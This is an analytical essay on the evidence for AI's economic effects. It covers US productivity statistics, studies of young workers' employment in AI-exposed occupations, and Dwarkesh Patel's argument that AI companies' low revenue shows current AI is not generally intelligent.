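Labour productivity in US businesses outside farming grew at an annualised rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026. Quarterly figures are erratic, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics had just revised its estimate for the second quarter from 1.4 to 2.1 percent. Over the year to the third quarter, productivity rose by 2.1 percent. It has grown by 2.2 percent a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5 percent between 2007 and 2019.

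Recent US productivity growth is clearly faster than in the 2010s but ordinary by historical standards. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) gives an average of 2.1 percent a year since 1947. Growth also has not sped up as AI has improved. It fell from 3.2 percent in 2024 to 2.3 percent in 2025, according to Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026), so the best of these years came before AI agents were in wide use.

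The timing also makes it unlikely that AI started the improvement. The economist Chad Syverson, writing for the Economic Innovation Group (2026), dates the faster growth to mid-2022, when investment in AI was still small relative to the economy. He thinks AI may be contributing now, and compared industries for signs of this. Industries that used more AI tended to have a larger pickup in their contribution to productivity growth, but the relationship was weak enough that it could be due to chance. Excluding retail, where productivity accelerated with little use of AI, more than doubles the correlation, though Syverson warns against dropping an industry because it doesn't fit the pattern. Carollo and colleagues also conclude that AI's effect on national productivity has been small and that the recent pickup mostly has older causes.

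TFP shows even less sign of a boom. Firms can temporarily raise output per hour by running their equipment harder, and economists at the San Francisco Fed publish a version of TFP that removes this effect. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* reports that this adjusted TFP grew by only 0.07 percent in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while labour productivity grew by about 2.5 percent. Changes in the workforce may also have raised labour productivity. Mint notes that tighter immigration policy removed many workers from farming and construction, where output per worker is relatively low, which raises the average without making anyone more productive. The St. Louis Fed's *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality of Monetary Policy Today?* gives a staff estimate of a 25 percent probability that the economy was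 in a period of high productivity growth in early 2026.

AI's clearest effect on GDP so far comes from building it rather than using it. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) simulated the data-centre boom with the Federal Reserve's main model of the economy. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3 percent of GDP above its earlier trend. About one percentage point of that went on imported equipment, which does not add to US GDP, so the extra spending raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent. The rise in share prices, which encourages people to spend, brings the total to about 0.6 percent.

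Both figures measure demand. Data centres would have raised GDP by the same 0.3 percent even if the AI running in them had been useless, so the figure is not evidence that the AI is capable. Furman believes AI has also begun to raise productivity slightly, but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

### The system, the user and the workflow

A speed-up is how much faster people work with AI than without it, so it depends on the person as much as on the AI. Novice customer support agents gained more than experienced ones because they had more to learn, not because their AI was more capable.

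METR's slowdown is especially hard to attribute to the AI, because the developers were free not to use it. If they had known when it would help, they would have used it only then and lost little or no time. The 19 percent slowdown therefore partly reflects their overconfidence in AI. But the result does show a limit of the AI available in early 2025. If Claude could have done these tasks reliably on its own, the developers would have saved most of their time, so it evidently could not yet maintain large, mature projects to the standards of the people who ran them. It might still have been excellent at writing new programs.

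A large speed-up does not prove generality, since specialized tools such as farm machinery have also produced one. Productivity gains from one system in many unrelated occupations would be better evidence, if the system did a substantial part of the work and did not just make information easier to find.

An experiment can isolate the system's contribution only if it changes the model and keeps the people, tasks and workflow the same. METR's two trials come closest, because ten developers took part in both. In the first trial, tasks took 1.19 times as long with AI as without it. In the second, the ratio for the returning developers was 0.82, about 31 percent lower. Better models probably explain some of the change, but the developers also had more practice with AI by then and chose different tasks, and the 1.19 is an average for all 16 original participants. The confidence intervals are also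 wide, so the 31 percent is only a rough indication.

Researchers can also check whether the result still depends on the user. Cruces, Fernandez Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?*, found that people who used an AI assistant intensively performed well regardless of how much time and effort they put in. The differences between more and less educated participants reappeared in a later exercise without AI. When the user's effort hardly affects the quality of the work, the system deserves most of the credit, and researchers could learn more by testing it alone.

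The measured speed-up can also stop rising while the AI keeps improving. Suppose a person takes an hour to write a report, and a firm requires someone to spend 20 minutes reading each AI draft. Once the drafts need no corrections, the AI saves 40 minutes. A much better model would save the same 40 minutes until the firm trusted it enough to drop the check.

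## Effects on jobs

Displacement is the loss of existing jobs because AI now does the work. It is the effect on employment closest to realised substitution, but several other changes look much the same in the statistics.

Suppose an accounting firm has 100 employees. If it dismisses ten of them because software now does their work, it has displaced them. If it doesn't replace the ten who retire or resign that year, it also ends up with 90 people, but nobody has lost a job. The people it would have hired may find work in another occupation, such as nursing, which economists call reallocation. The firm might also dismiss ten people because it has lost a large client and tell reporters that AI made them redundant, even though AI has not replaced any of them.

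Critics use the term "AI-washing" for companies blaming AI for layoffs they would have made anyway. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in February 2026 that some companies do this, according to Clubic's *L'IA n'a pas détruit le marché du travail*. The same article reports that US employers cited AI for about 55,000 of the 1.2 million job cuts they announced in 2025, or 4.5 percent. The share has risen since. SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?*, a research review from Stanford University, cites a June 2026 news report that AI had become the most common stated reason for job cuts.

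It can be hard to establish even what reason a company gave for its layoffs. Amazon announced more than 30,000 job cuts between October 2025 and January 2026. Clubic lists them among cuts that companies attributed to the move to AI, but Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon attributed them to a drive against bureaucracy. SIEPR points out that some firms also seem to lay people off to free up money for AI investments. AI causes those layoffs through its cost, which the firm has to cover even if the AI turns out to be useless.

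Announcements are poor evidence of what AI can do. In Census Bureau data, only 5 percent of firms report that AI has affected their employment, and increases are as common as decreases.

### How a difference-in-differences comparison works

Employment records avoid the problem of firms' stated reasons, but they don't show why employment changed. If an occupation shrinks, the cause might be AI, a recession or a change in tax law. Economists usually deal with this by comparing a group that AI should affect with one that it should affect much less. In this method, called difference-in-differences, they measure how each group's employment changed between two dates, then subtract one change from the other.

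The best-known recent example is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a study of US workers aged 22 to 25. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of these workers fell by about 11 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the rest. The gap was about 21 percentage points, which left the exposed occupations with about 19 percent fewer young workers than if they had grown at the same rate as the others.

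The subtraction removes anything that affects both groups equally. A recession that cut employment by 5 percent everywhere, for example, would lower both figures and leave the gap about the same. Anything else that affects only one group would change the gap, so the method assumes that the groups would have changed in step without AI. Nobody can observe whether they would have, so economists can only check whether the groups moved in step before the base date, and whether the gap also appears among people whom AI should not have affected.

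Reallocation can also exaggerate the result. Suppose both groups would have stayed at 1,000 workers without AI, but 100 people who would have gone into exposed occupations go into the others instead. The exposed group now has 900 workers, 18 percent fewer than the other group's 1,100, although total employment is unchanged and only 100 of the 2,000 people are in a different kind of job than they would have had without AI.

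### Young workers in the ADP payroll data

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records from the payroll company ADP to follow a fixed set of firms, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees, from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by the exposure scores from *GPTs are GPTs* and divided them into fifths. The "exposed" occupations in the 19 percent gap are the top two fifths.

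Researchers found no widespread displacement among workers of all ages taken together. Employment grew by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations, compared with 6 percent in the whole sample. Experienced workers in exposed occupations did about as well as experienced workers elsewhere. Only young workers in exposed occupations fell clearly behind, and their gap widened from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent in June 2026.

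Most of the gap comes from slower hiring. The rate at which young workers left their jobs fell after 2022, and it fell at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. If firms had been dismissing young workers to replace them with AI, the rate should have risen in the most exposed occupations. The people harmed were mainly those who were never hired, as with the accounting firm that doesn't replace people who leave.

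The gap is also related to how people use AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's data on Claude conversations to compare occupations where users mostly hand over whole tasks with those where they mostly work alongside Claude. Young workers' employment grew more slowly where delegation was more common, by about 10 percentage points for each standard deviation increase in delegation. The relationship weakened steadily with age. Working alongside Claude had no clear relationship with employment for young workers and a slightly positive one for workers over 40. The measure is rough because the share of delegation in such logs depends partly on which product people use, but it is hard to see why interest rates would produce this pattern.

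### Other explanations for the gap

ChatGPT's effect on jobs is hard to isolate because other changes happened around the time of its release. The US central bank had begun to raise interest rates in March 2022, technology firms were about to reverse their pandemic hiring, and many offices had recently gone remote. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked each of these explanations. Leaving out computer occupations hardly changed their estimate, and leaving out technology firms reduced it only slightly. For interest rates and remote work, they compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth and adjusted for differences between occupations.

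| Adjustment | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 points |
| How often job adverts offer remote work | 15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 points |
| All three | 8.0 points |

Adjusting for interest rates and remote work makes little difference, but adjusting for education halves the gap. With all three adjustments, the standard error is 5.7 points, so the true figure could plausibly be from slightly below zero to about 19 points.

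Adjusting for education removes part of AI's real effect if occupations with many graduates are struggling because AI is good at what people learn at university. The adjustment is right if they are struggling for another reason, such as the damage that the pandemic did to students' education. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two estimates, roughly 9 and 18 points, as a range.

Employment of young workers in the most and least exposed occupations also diverged before ChatGPT. During the pandemic, it rose by about 13 points in the most exposed occupations relative to the least exposed. It has since fallen by about 30 points on the same measure, and the first 13 only reversed the earlier gain. That gain had disappeared by November 2022, so the end of the pandemic boom does not easily explain why the decline continued for more than three years afterwards.

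The start of the decline is harder to blame on AI. According to OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the Harvard economist David Deming says that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT's release, and he suspects remote work was the cause. The New York Fed found that companies are less likely to hire recent graduates into jobs that people can do remotely, perhaps because beginners learn less when their colleagues are at home. AI models could also do very little in 2022. An earlier version of the Canaries paper adjusted for other factors and found that the decline only became notable in 2024. SIEPR considers AI a more plausible cause from then on, because both the models and their adoption had advanced.

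The size of the gap may be specific to ADP's clients, which tend to be larger firms. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 points in the ADP data but only 2.2 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households, and the second figure could be due to chance. The gaps were similar in professional, information and financial services, at 23.1 points in the ADP data and 21.3 in the survey. In education, health and public administration, however, exposed occupations did worse in the ADP data and much better in the survey. Part of the discrepancy may come from changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey. A fixed set of firms also leaves out new companies, which might be hiring some of the young people that established firms turn away.

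Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive facts, not estimates of AI's causal effect. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary they published with the revision, they add that estimates that account for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to the details of the method.

### Graduates, the national workforce and Denmark

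Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no jump in unemployment among US graduates aged 22 to 25 in the summer of 2026. If AI were shutting graduates out of work, the effect should have been visible then, because a new class was entering the job market and firms were using AI more than ever. Unemployment among new graduates is always highest in June, July and August, nearly two percentage points above the rest of the year, so Fairlie and Wu used household survey data to compare those months with the same months in the previous four years. Unemployment among recent graduates also did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without a degree.

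Fairlie and Wu also counted "sidelined" graduates, who want a job but have not looked for one in the past four weeks. Including them raised the rate by nearly two points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026. They did find some evidence that unemployment was related to how easily people in an occupation can work remotely, which supports Deming's suspicion.

Unemployment among young graduates has nonetheless risen by 1.6 percentage points in three years, to 5.6 percent in early 2026. It also rose among young workers without degrees, who are much less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* concludes from this that AI is probably not the main cause.

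The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, looks for effects on the whole US workforce. Its October 14 update found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). It also found no clear change in the mix of occupations coinciding with AI's arrival. SIEPR reports a similar result for unemployment, which since 2022 has risen by 0.77 percentage points among workers in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth.

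A study of the whole workforce could easily miss the employment gap in the Canaries paper, which is among young workers in exposed occupations. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) puts workers aged 22 to 25 at 7.4 percent of employment in the ADP sample. About 57 percent of them worked in the exposed occupations, so this group made up 4.2 percent of all workers. If 210 jobs are missing for every 1,000 workers in this group, the total shortfall is about 0.9 percent of employment, spread over three and a half years.

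Most of these studies measure only how exposed an occupation is to AI, and have to assume that exposed workers' employers use it. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) instead asked Danish workers in 11 highly exposed occupations, including software developers, journalists and office clerks, and linked the survey to government records of pay and hours. They then compared chatbot users with similar non-users, before and after ChatGPT's release. By December 2024, the average effects on earnings and hours were close to zero, and the estimates ruled out average effects larger than 2 percent.

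Early-career employment in exposed occupations also fell in Denmark. But Humlum and Vestergaard found that workplaces that encouraged chatbots changed their hiring of young workers no differently from those that did not. If chatbots were replacing beginners, one would expect a steeper fall where employers encouraged chatbot use. This is the strongest evidence that something other than AI explains at least the early part of the decline.

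This evidence is not conclusive, though. Even where employers did nothing to promote chatbots, about 40 percent of workers had used one at work, so some of the comparison group was using AI too. A firm may also stop hiring because it expects AI to improve, before it has adopted any. The data end in 2024, before most firms had access to AI agents that could complete long tasks. In the US, by contrast, a study by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI, relative to firms that did not. However, they inferred adoption from job adverts, which may be a poor guide to whether employees use chatbots.

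### High-risk occupations and missing jobs

Two comparisons that cover workers of all ages find larger changes, but both start before ChatGPT was released. *AI and the US labour market*, an analysis by Moder and Pommer for the European Central Bank, sorts US occupations by an index of how likely AI is to replace the people in them. Between 2019 and 2025, employment fell by more than 4 percent in high-risk occupations, such as economists and graphic designers, and grew by 13 percent in low-risk ones, such as electricians and high school teachers. After adjusting for changes in each industry, Moder and Pommer estimate a gap of around 15 percentage points.

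Moder and Pommer interpret this as evidence that AI has already moved jobs between occupations. But half of their six-year period had passed before ChatGPT existed, so chatbots can't have caused any gap that had opened by then. They report that the gap has grown faster since late 2022, which is better evidence of an effect from AI, though interest rates changed at about the same time. Such a gap also need not mean fewer jobs overall, as the example of the 100 people who choose a different occupation shows.

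*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), published by Axios in November, reports on a study by the Burning Glass Institute and the group RAISE US. The US has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if employment had followed its 2005–2019 trend. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say the shortfall comes from firms not hiring rather than from layoffs, as in the ADP data.

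The 1.5 million shortfall depends heavily on the old trend. Growth only two-thirds of a percentage point a year slower than before would produce it over the roughly seven years since 2019. The researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible causes, and slower labour force growth could be another.

Freelance markets respond faster because a client who no longer needs a writer can stop ordering. Four months after ChatGPT's release, writing jobs on one online platform had fallen by 2 percent and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2 percent, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Another study found that demand for freelance skills that AI can replace, such as writing and translation, fell sharply, while demand for machine-learning programming rose by 24 percent. The timing of these changes fits AI as the cause much better than it does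 for graduate hiring, and chatbots of that period could do the affected work.

### How the studies can all be right

Each of these results answers a somewhat different question.

| Study | Data | Comparison | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Payrolls of US firms | Workers aged 22–25 in more and less exposed occupations | November 2022 to June 2026 | Employment gap of 19% |
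| Fairlie and Wu | US household survey | Recent graduates, older graduates and young people without degrees | Summer 2026 and the four summers before | No significant rise in unemployment |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danish survey and government records | Users and non-users of chatbots in 11 occupations | To December 2024 | No effect on pay or hours above 2% |
| Moder and Pommer | US employment by occupation | High-risk and low-risk occupations, all ages | 2019 to 2025 | Gap of about 15 points |

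A study's result depends on the outcome it measures as much as on the data it uses. If a graduate who hoped to become a programmer works in a shop instead, the exposed occupations have one fewer worker and the others have one more. In Fairlie and Wu's data the same graduate is employed, so unemployment doesn't rise. Household surveys also contain few people of any one age and occupation, so a result that is not statistically significant may mean that there was no effect or that the survey was too small to detect one.

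Researchers also disagree about which occupations are exposed. Moder and Pommer put high school teachers in their low-risk group because their index estimates whether AI will substitute for people. Humlum and Vestergaard count teachers among their 11 highly exposed occupations because chatbots can save teachers time on at least one task. Strong hiring of teachers would widen the employment gap between less and more exposed occupations under the first definition and narrow it under the second.

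The same data can give different results depending on the base year. In the ADP sample, young workers in the most exposed occupations have lost about 30 points relative to the least exposed since the pandemic peak in the middle of 2020, but about 17 since 2018–2019. Fairlie and Wu avoid relying on a single base year for this reason.

### Pay

The three studies that measured pay found little or no effect on it. Moder and Pommer found no significant effect of substitution risk on median hourly wages, and the estimated effects on earnings in Denmark are close to zero even among people who use chatbots every day. In the ADP data, base pay followed similar trends in more and less exposed occupations. Among young people starting a new job, pay had no obvious relationship with exposure.

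Lower demand for beginners would normally reduce their pay, but employers are often reluctant to cut salaries and may instead hire fewer people at the usual rate. ADP's base pay figures also exclude bonuses and shares, which are common in the most exposed occupations. Or two opposing effects on pay may cancel out. The economists David Autor and Neil Thompson argue that automating the easy part of a job can raise pay, because the remaining work requires more expertise, while automating the expert part lowers it.

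The Danish study did find one group whose pay changed. Chatbot users were more likely to change occupation, and the earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers. There were too few of them to affect the average. People who change occupation may be more ambitious than those who stay, so the chatbots didn't necessarily cause the faster growth.

### Beginners and written knowledge

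If AI does explain much of the gap among young workers, this could be a sign of either broad or narrow ability, depending on why AI affects beginners but not experienced people in the same occupations.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is better at codified knowledge, which is written down in textbooks or manuals, than at tacit knowledge, which comes from practice. A new customer service agent can learn the refund policy from a manual, but it takes experience to sense that a polite customer is about to cancel. AI models learn largely from text, so they would compete with beginners, who have mostly codified knowledge, and make experienced people more productive.

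To test this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues rated each occupation's codified knowledge, mainly by the formal education it requires, and its tacit knowledge, mainly by the work experience and on-the-job training it requires. Young workers' employment grew more slowly in occupations with more codified knowledge, and experienced workers' employment grew faster in occupations with more tacit knowledge. Adjusting for the share of graduates removes the first relationship but not the second. Codified knowledge and university education overlap too much to separate in the data.

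On this explanation, AI's ability covers many subjects but doesn't include what people learn on the job. Software development, bookkeeping and customer service have little in common except that people have written down much of what a beginner needs to know. Employers hire beginners partly for what they will know in five years. A system that does a beginner's tasks but never learns from doing them wouldn't meet any definition of general intelligence based on learning. This fits the cognitive tests by Hendrycks and colleagues, in which GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage.

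But the age pattern may reflect how firms shrink more than what AI can do. A firm that needs fewer people usually stops hiring before it dismisses anyone, and new hires make up a larger share of young workers than of older ones. Suppose each year's new hires are 40 percent of a firm's young workers and 10 percent of its older ones, and the firm cuts all hiring by a quarter. After a year, it has 10 percent fewer young workers than it otherwise would, but only 2.5 percent fewer older ones. AI could therefore appear to threaten mainly beginners even if it could do everyone's work equally well.

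Brynjolfsson and colleagues have some evidence against this. They find a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, where more and less exposed occupations differ less in how much they depend on new hires. Firms in their sample also cut hiring of exposed young workers below the level needed to keep their numbers stable, but did not do so for other groups. However, hiring and departures influence each other, so this isn't conclusive.

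AI may also lack some tacit knowledge only because nobody has supplied it. The Harvard economist Raffaella Sadun, quoted by the Harvard Gazette, describes tacit knowledge as context about a firm's market, the employee's role and the available resources. Meeting notes could record much of this context. If a firm recorded it and gave its AI access, experienced workers might become easier to replace without any improvement in the model.

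The gap is a poor guide to how fast AI is improving. It grew to 15 percent over the 32 months to July 2025, about 0.5 points a month, and by another 4 points over the next 11 months, slightly under 0.4 points a month. AI improved a lot in that second period, when the best systems went from failing nearly every freelance project in the Remote Labor Index to completing a substantial number. If employment of beginners closely tracked AI capability, the gap should have widened faster.

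Even if AI caused the fall, the fall is therefore evidence only that AI can do a good deal of routine written work in many fields well enough for some employers to hire fewer beginners. Trials on paid work had already shown this ability more directly. A fall in the hiring of experienced people for jobs that depend on tacit knowledge would be stronger evidence of general ability if it were concentrated in firms that use AI heavily.

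## Would general intelligence already show in the economy?

AI has probably slowed the hiring of some beginners, but it has left most people's jobs much as they were. Some observers take so small an effect as evidence that AI cannot yet be generally intelligent. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made the best-known case for this. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, rejects the usual explanation, that new technology takes a long time to spread, as "cope" (slang for a comforting excuse), and quotes the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes in support. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

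1. A general intelligence could do most knowledge work.
2. Firms would take it on faster than they hire people.
3. They would pay trillions of dollars a year for it.
4. AI companies earn far less than that.
5. So today's systems are not generally intelligent.

If the premises are true, the conclusion follows. Anyone can check roughly what AI companies earn, but the premises about how quickly firms would adopt a general intelligence and what they would pay for it are predictions about a technology no firm has ever had.

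### What a general intelligence could do

Patel defines AGI as, say, a system that could completely automate 95 percent of knowledge-work jobs, which makes the first premise true by definition. The premise is less certain under a cognitive definition like the one from Hendrycks and colleagues, because a system that met it would still start most jobs as a trainee.

The system's usefulness would then depend on how well it learned. Patel describes a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist had been looking at slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. The AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and that training a model for it would be easy. Patel thinks this reply misses why employers value people. Each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and building a training process for every such small task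 would not be worth the cost. A person learns these tasks from a colleague's explanation or from experience, and does a hundred of them a day.

Byrnes (2025), in *Four ways Econ makes people dumber re: future AI*, includes learning in his definition of AGI. He means a system that can do on its own what ambitious adults do, such as founding companies, doing research and picking up new skills. Such a system could clearly do most knowledge work.

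A lower standard, such as the Competent level in Levels of AGI, weakens the premise. A Competent system only has to match the median skilled adult. Patel himself points out that the best people produce a disproportionate share of the value in knowledge work, so comparing AI with the median person overestimates what it will earn. People could still do much of the best-paid work after a Competent AGI is built.

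### Hiring an AI

Byrnes argues that an AGI could find a place in the economy immediately by doing the same things that skilled and entrepreneurial immigrants do. Patel adds that an AGI would be easier to hire than a person, because it could read all of a company's messages and files within minutes and absorb whatever the firm's other AI workers had learned. Employers also struggle to tell good applicants from bad ones, but with an AGI they could avoid this problem by starting another copy of a system they had already tested.

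In 2025 US employers hired about five million people a month, mostly to replace others who had left. If an AGI had filled only a tenth of those vacancies for a year, without any layoffs, it would have taken six million jobs, or nearly 4 percent of US employment. An effect that large would have been noticeable without a difference-in-differences comparison.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread about as slowly as earlier technologies did, because people, organisations and laws take time to change. They also think that slow adoption holds back capability. *Lab vs. Life*, Second Thoughts' analysis of their position, explains that each round of AI progress would have to wait until the previous one was widely deployed. Believers in faster progress reply that developers can improve some skills, such as programming, in the laboratory, and that these may carry over to other work. In a July 2026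 talk, *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), Narayanan restated the view but allowed that something like recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI, could break the pattern. Even then, he argued, no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

Several earlier technologies took decades to spread. Electric power started to spread in the 1890s, overtook steam around 1920 and completed the transition by the 1940s, according to AEI's *Transformative growth with AI is likely*. Automatic machines took nearly a century to replace hand-operated telephone switchboards.

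The economic historian Paul David explained the delay in factories in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried power from the shafts to the machines. Many owners first used electricity to turn the same shafts, and gained little. The big gains came when each machine got its own motor, because a factory could then have a single storey and a layout that followed the order of the work. But that usually required a new building, and owners were reluctant to scrap an old one that still made money. Electric motors worked well long before most factories had changed, so the lack of a productivity boom in 1900 was weak evidence about what motors could do.

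Other long delays came from limits in the technology itself. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of mines in 1712, but steamships and locomotives came about a century later. His engine could only move back and forth, used enormous amounts of fuel and filled a small shed. Reorganising work around it could not have made it suitable for a locomotive. Someone in 1750 who concluded from the widespread use of horses that steam engines could not yet do most of their work would have been right. History therefore has precedents for both sides, who disagree about whether today's AI is more like the electric motor of 1900 or the steam engine of 1712.

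Reorganisation also distorts productivity statistics. Suppose a firm's 100 employees produce $10 million a year, and ten of them spend a year redesigning its work around AI. Output falls to $9 million, and measured productivity falls by 10 percent, because statisticians mostly don't count a better way of working as output. If the redesign is worth the $1 million in lost sales, the firm has produced as much as before. When output reaches $12 million the following year, measured productivity rises by a third, although some of the work behind the increase was done earlier. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson named this dip and recovery the productivity J-curve.

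The J-curve may help explain weak productivity figures, but it explains little about AI companies' revenue, because a firm redesigning its work around AI usually pays for the AI from the start, and the seller records the money at once.

Patel's general reply is that a system like a human worker would need no reorganisation. Owners had to rebuild their factories because a motor can't work out where it would be useful, as a new employee can. On this view, some apparent obstacles to adoption look more like failings of the AI. Fuller estimates that only about a third of firms' AI experiments succeed, and suspects that bad data and untrained staff cause the failures. But a good human analyst would notice bad data and look for better data, and nobody would need a course on how to work with the analyst.

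The reply is much weaker where the obstacle is law or trust, as Byrnes's own comparison shows. A surgeon who moves to the US usually has to pass American exams and repeat years of hospital training before operating there, though the surgeon's skill has not changed. AI cannot hold a medical licence. A company's lawyers and security staff also have to agree before a new system reads all of the company's messages and files.

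In *Dario Amodei*, an interview from February 2026, Patel asked Anthropic's chief executive whether diffusion was cope. Amodei answered that capability and diffusion were both growing exponentially, with diffusion lagging behind. He expects AI to spread much faster than any earlier technology, but not instantly. A start-up can begin using Claude Code almost at once, while a large company must first complete legal and security reviews and then introduce it to thousands of programmers. Amodei has a commercial interest in this answer, since it lets a company describe its product as extremely capable while the effects are still modest. But he also conceded that people would know if a "country of geniuses in a data center", his phrase for the AI he expects within a few years, already existed.

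The cases where AI has spread fastest support a lag of months or a few years rather than decades. Demand for freelance writing fell within four months of ChatGPT's release, and programmers took up AI quickly once it could do much of their work. However, freelance writers and programmers are unusually easy to reach, and neither group needs a licence.

### What firms would pay

Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so Patel expects firms to spend trillions on AI that could do their work. He has since made the same argument about prices. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, quotes his estimate that an H100, a common AI chip, should rent for over $250,000 a year if it could run a human-level software engineer. That is 15 times the current price. Patel thinks AI is cheap partly because it can't do many of the things that top people do.

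Both versions assume that the seller can charge roughly what a worker costs, and competition could prevent that. Imagine that an engineer costs $250,000 a year and three companies offer equally good AI engineers, each running on one chip that rents for $17,000. If one company charges $250,000, another can win its customers by charging less, so the price falls towards $17,000 and customers keep most of the difference.

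Companies that use AI may not keep the gains for long if they compete with one another. In *The AI revolution is here. Will the economy survive the transition?*, a written debate, the investor Michael Burry recalls two rival department stores. When one installed an escalator, the other had to follow, and neither ended up better off. He expects most uses of AI to turn out the same way. Shoppers benefit then, but their gain doesn't appear in AI companies' revenue or in the profits of the businesses that buy AI.

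AI companies do seem to compete hard on price. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #188* that OpenAI presented GPT-6.1 Sol as close in quality to its more expensive Astra model. Sol cost $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the same as Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

Still, competition probably can't explain the whole shortfall. If AI did work that now earns people $20 trillion a year, a low reading of "tens of trillions", for a fifteenth of those wages, its sellers would take in about $1.3 trillion a year. Revenue would stay below $200 billion only if AI cost less than 1 percent of what people cost and customers bought no more work at the lower price.

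If every chip could replace an engineer, the rent for a chip would be unlikely to stay at $17,000 either. Firms competing for chips would push the rent up, while the supply of AI engineers would push human wages down. In Restrepo's model, wages eventually converge to the value of the computing power needed to do the same work. AI companies might then collect enormous revenue but pay most of it to the owners of the chips. Revenue is therefore a better sign of general intelligence than profit, which could remain small however capable the systems were.

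Another doubt is whether anyone would want so much extra work. Byrnes answers by comparing AGIs with a growing population. More people produce more of almost everything, but they also want more, and prices tend to fall as producers gain experience. AIs that worked on ambitious projects, such as curing cancer, would need supplies and services too. This is a reasonable account of the long run, but in the first year or two, a firm with a thousand extra engineers might lack useful work for them.

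### How large the gap is

Patel wrote in December 2025 that AI companies' revenue was "4 orders of magnitude", or 10,000 times, too low. His figure for wages is plausible, since the world produces over $110 trillion a year and labour receives about half of it. But he exaggerated the gap. A ten-thousandth of $20 trillion is $2 billion, and Altman had announced a month earlier that OpenAI expected to end the year with annualized revenue above $20 billion. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic's revenue had reached $9 or $10 billion.

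The gap has since narrowed. Anthropic's revenue had risen to about $1 billion a year by the end of 2024, so the 86-fold increase in its filing corresponds to at most about $86 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026. The last row of the table assumes, only for illustration, that all other AI companies combined have the same revenue.

| | Revenue a year | Factor by which it falls short of $20 trillion |
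|---|---|---|
| What "4 orders of magnitude" implies | $2 billion | 10,000 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2025 | About $30 billion | 670 |
| Anthropic alone, third quarter of 2026 | At most $86 billion | 230 |
| Anthropic and others, if the others match it | At most $172 billion | 120 |

The shortfall was therefore closer to three orders of magnitude when Patel wrote, and may now be about two. AI companies still earn far less than the trillions he would expect from AGI, so the fourth premise holds.

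Revenue is a rough measure in other ways. If a company buys $80 worth of AI from Anthropic and builds it into a coding tool that it sells to a programmer for $100, the two companies report $180 between them, though the programmer paid only $100. Revenue also includes subscriptions from people who use a chatbot for recipes, but leaves out free use and work that AI does inside the company that built it.

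Revenue growth can slow even while technical progress speeds up. In November 2026, Dwarkesh Patel asked Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, why revenue growth was slowing when METR had found that the pace of AI progress had doubled (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*). METR's finding was about Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks, which may not be the tasks that most customers need done.

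### How much the missing effect should change a belief

Since the second and third premises are uncertain, the argument can make general intelligence less probable but cannot rule it out. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows by how much. Let G be the hypothesis that current AI is generally intelligent, and E the observation that the economy shows no large effect:

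odds of G after E = odds of G before E × (probability of E if G is true ÷ probability of E if G is false)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. If E is equally probable whether or not G is true, the ratio is 1 and observing E doesn't change the probability of G. The further the ratio falls below 1, the more strongly E counts against G.

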